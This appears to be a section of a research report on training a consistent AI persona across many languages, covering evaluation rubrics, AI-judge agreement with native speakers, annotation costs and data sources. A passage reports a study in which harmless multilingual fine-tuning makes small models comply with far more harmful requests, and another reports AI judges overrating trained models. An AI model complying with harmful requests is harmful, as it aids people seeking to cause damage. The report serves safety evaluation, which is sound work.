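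| Dimension | What it covers | Closeness to persona |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Coherence, clarity, grammar | Low |
| Tone | Style or "voice": helpful, insightful, engaging, fair | High |
| Localized tone | Politeness, formality, humor, local expressions | High |
| Localized factuality | Accuracy and completeness about local matters | Low |

Tone and localized tone come closest to persona, but the ratings measure whether a tone is good, not whether it is the same in every language. The rubrics also describe a particular character that shows empathy, avoids preaching and asks follow-up questions. One rewards the use of tools such as a "Reels plugin", a reference to Meta's short videos. A deliberately terse assistant would score badly in all 47 varieties, so a developer whose constitution describes a different character would have to rewrite the rubrics.

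People needed clear definitions before they could agree. In a pilot, the researchers struggled to agree on localized tone even in languages they spoke themselves. With better guidelines and a screening test for annotators, agreement reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures agreement within each language, so it doesn't show that a 4 from a Turkish annotator means the same as a 4 from a Bengali one.

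AI judges did much worse here than on M-RewardBench. When GPT-4.1 scored two answers side by side, it matched the human verdict (first better, second better or tie) 59.2% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. When it scored each answer alone, it matched only 41.7% of the time. The best judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached 62.6%. A smaller trained judge ranged from 82.1% in Turkish to 37.9% in Bengali, but some of that difference is noise, because each language had only about 38 test pairs, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 points. A judge trained on the English ratings alone did worse across the 47 varieties than the same judge without this training.

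The researchers then used the smaller judge as a reward model to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, leaving out localized factuality. The table compares how a different trained judge and native speakers rated the result in the same ten languages.

| Rater | Trained model won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) | Gain in average score (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 69.7 | 20.7 | 9.6 | +0.86 |
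| Native speakers | 55.7 | 9.1 | 35.2 | +0.36 |

The model improved, but the judge overstated the gain by half a point. Native speakers preferred the original answer in more than a third of cases, while the judge did so in fewer than a tenth. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges favor a caricature of native style. In character training, such a judge could reward German answers for overusing idioms, or Hindi answers for being more effusive than native speakers would be. All ten languages have plenty of data, so the gap between the judge and native speakers could be larger in languages with less.

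### The price of a comparison

If human judgment is more reliable, the obvious alternative is to pay for it. The largest mixture in the 23-language experiment had 230,000 pairs, 10,000 per language. At three minutes a comparison, people would need

230,000 × 3 / 60 = 11,500 hours

which is about seven years of full-time work for one person. Three minutes is not generous. A MENLO request and its two answers total about 1,460 tokens. If two tokens make a word on average across these languages, that is 730 words, which take about three minutes just to read.

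Whitehouse and colleagues say only that they paid annotators according to local regulations, so the $20 an hour in the next table is an assumption that covers wages and recruitment. For AI judging, *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) gives an actual price of $195.30 for 52,500 pairs, or about 0.37 cents each. The estimates for generating text assume a small model that writes 2,500 tokens a second on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour. They also assume 600 tokens per answer to a request, 500 per reflection and 300 per conversation message.

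| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person compares each of 230,000 pairs | 11,500 hours of work | $230,000 |
| Three people compare each pair | 34,500 hours of work | $690,000 |
| An AI judge compares each pair | – | $860 |
| A model writes 64 answers to each of 230,000 requests | 980 processor hours | $2,000 |
| A model writes 12,000 character transcripts in English | 1.2 processor hours | $2.50 |
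| The same transcripts in a language that needs three times the tokens | 3.7 processor hours | $7 |

The fourth row follows CROCO's method, which discards 62 of every 64 answers. A method that needs only two answers per request would cost about $60. The transcripts are the 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations from the introspection stage of *Open Character Training*. Using larger models could multiply these costs by ten or more, but the transcripts would still be cheap. Having native speakers review 5% of the transcripts, at five minutes each, would take 50 hours and cost $1,000 per language, far more than generating them.

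The extra tokens matter more for the assistant's manner than for the budget. A limit of 600 tokens per answer might allow 450 words in English but only 150 in a language that needs three times as many tokens per word. The assistant could then learn to be terse in that language simply because of the token limit.

A larger budget doesn't solve a shortage of annotators. Comparing 10,000 pairs in one language takes 500 hours, which is five weeks for ten people working ten hours a week but almost a year for one person. Some languages in the Aya project had only one volunteer author. Vij and colleagues had few annotators for most of their ten languages, even with several governments taking part, and Whitehouse and colleagues limited their final human check to languages in which they could find qualified raters.

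People's time is therefore better spent checking the AI judge than replacing it. If a judge agrees with native speakers about 80% of the time, 250 pairs are enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. With three people per pair, this takes under 40 hours per language and costs about $17,000 for all 23 languages. The two responses in each pair should differ in the trait the developer wants to train, since a judge that is reliable on grammar can still be unreliable on candor.

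### Harmless data with uneven effects on safety

Each added language also needs testing after training, including tests of behavior that the new data doesn't cover. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues showed this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (June 2026). They translated 1,000 harmless requests and answers from English into eight languages and used each version to train six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. With repeated runs and variations, they examined 357 models.

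They then gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its training data. The table shows the share of requests the models complied with before and after training.

| Model and training language | Requests in English (%) | Requests in the training language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
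| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |

Training on Hindi data made Llama more willing to help with harmful requests in English and less willing in Hindi. The larger Gemma model (4 billion parameters) hardly changed in English after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Refusing to do harm is one of an assistant's expressed values, so data with no intended effect on character can create or widen a persona gap between languages.

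Tests of ability would not have revealed the change, because scores on a short version of the MMLU knowledge test rose with compliance in some models and fell in others. Translation quality does not explain most of the differences, since native speakers judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate but no more than 2% in any other language.

The researchers chose settings that change a model quickly, and gentler settings usually made the effect smaller but didn't remove it. The larger models in each family generally changed less, so a leading assistant may be more stable. But nobody can predict the direction of the change from the language alone. Repeating the test in 23 languages requires scoring 10,120 answers for every version of the model. At the price above, an AI judge could score them for less than $20, but native speakers have to check the translated requests first, as they did in this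 study.

### Four sources of data compared

The four main sources of multilingual data have different strengths.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Naturalness | Control over persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | Very low | More than 100 languages | Poor, especially in answers | High for content, low for formality and humor unless the translator has instructions |
| Synthetic, written by a model in the language | Low | Languages the model writes well | Good in those languages | High in principle, but the model passes on its own persona gap and the judge adds its errors |
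| Community-written | Little pay, much organizing | Wide but uneven | High | Low, unless the writers share a description of the character |
| Paid native writers and raters | About $1 per comparison, more for writing | Limited by recruitment | High | High, with a shared description and training |

Paid writing costs more than paid judging. If a writer needs 20 minutes to compose a request with one answer in character and one out of character, 1,000 such pairs take about 333 hours and cost $6,700 per language, or about $150,000 for 23 languages. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most volunteer projects could not. The largest mixture in the 23-language experiment had ten times as many pairs per language, though every pair written this way would show the trait.

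The best combination depends on how well the model already writes the language. For German or Hindi, a developer can have the model write most of the data and pay speakers to review the constitution, check the judge and write some of the contrasting pairs. Volunteers can suggest requests that outsiders would not think of.

Translated answers may have to suffice in Bashkir, where the AI judge is also weakest and few speakers are available to correct it. Those speakers should focus on whether an answer sounds natural, frank or kind, and leave the first grammar check to the AI judge.
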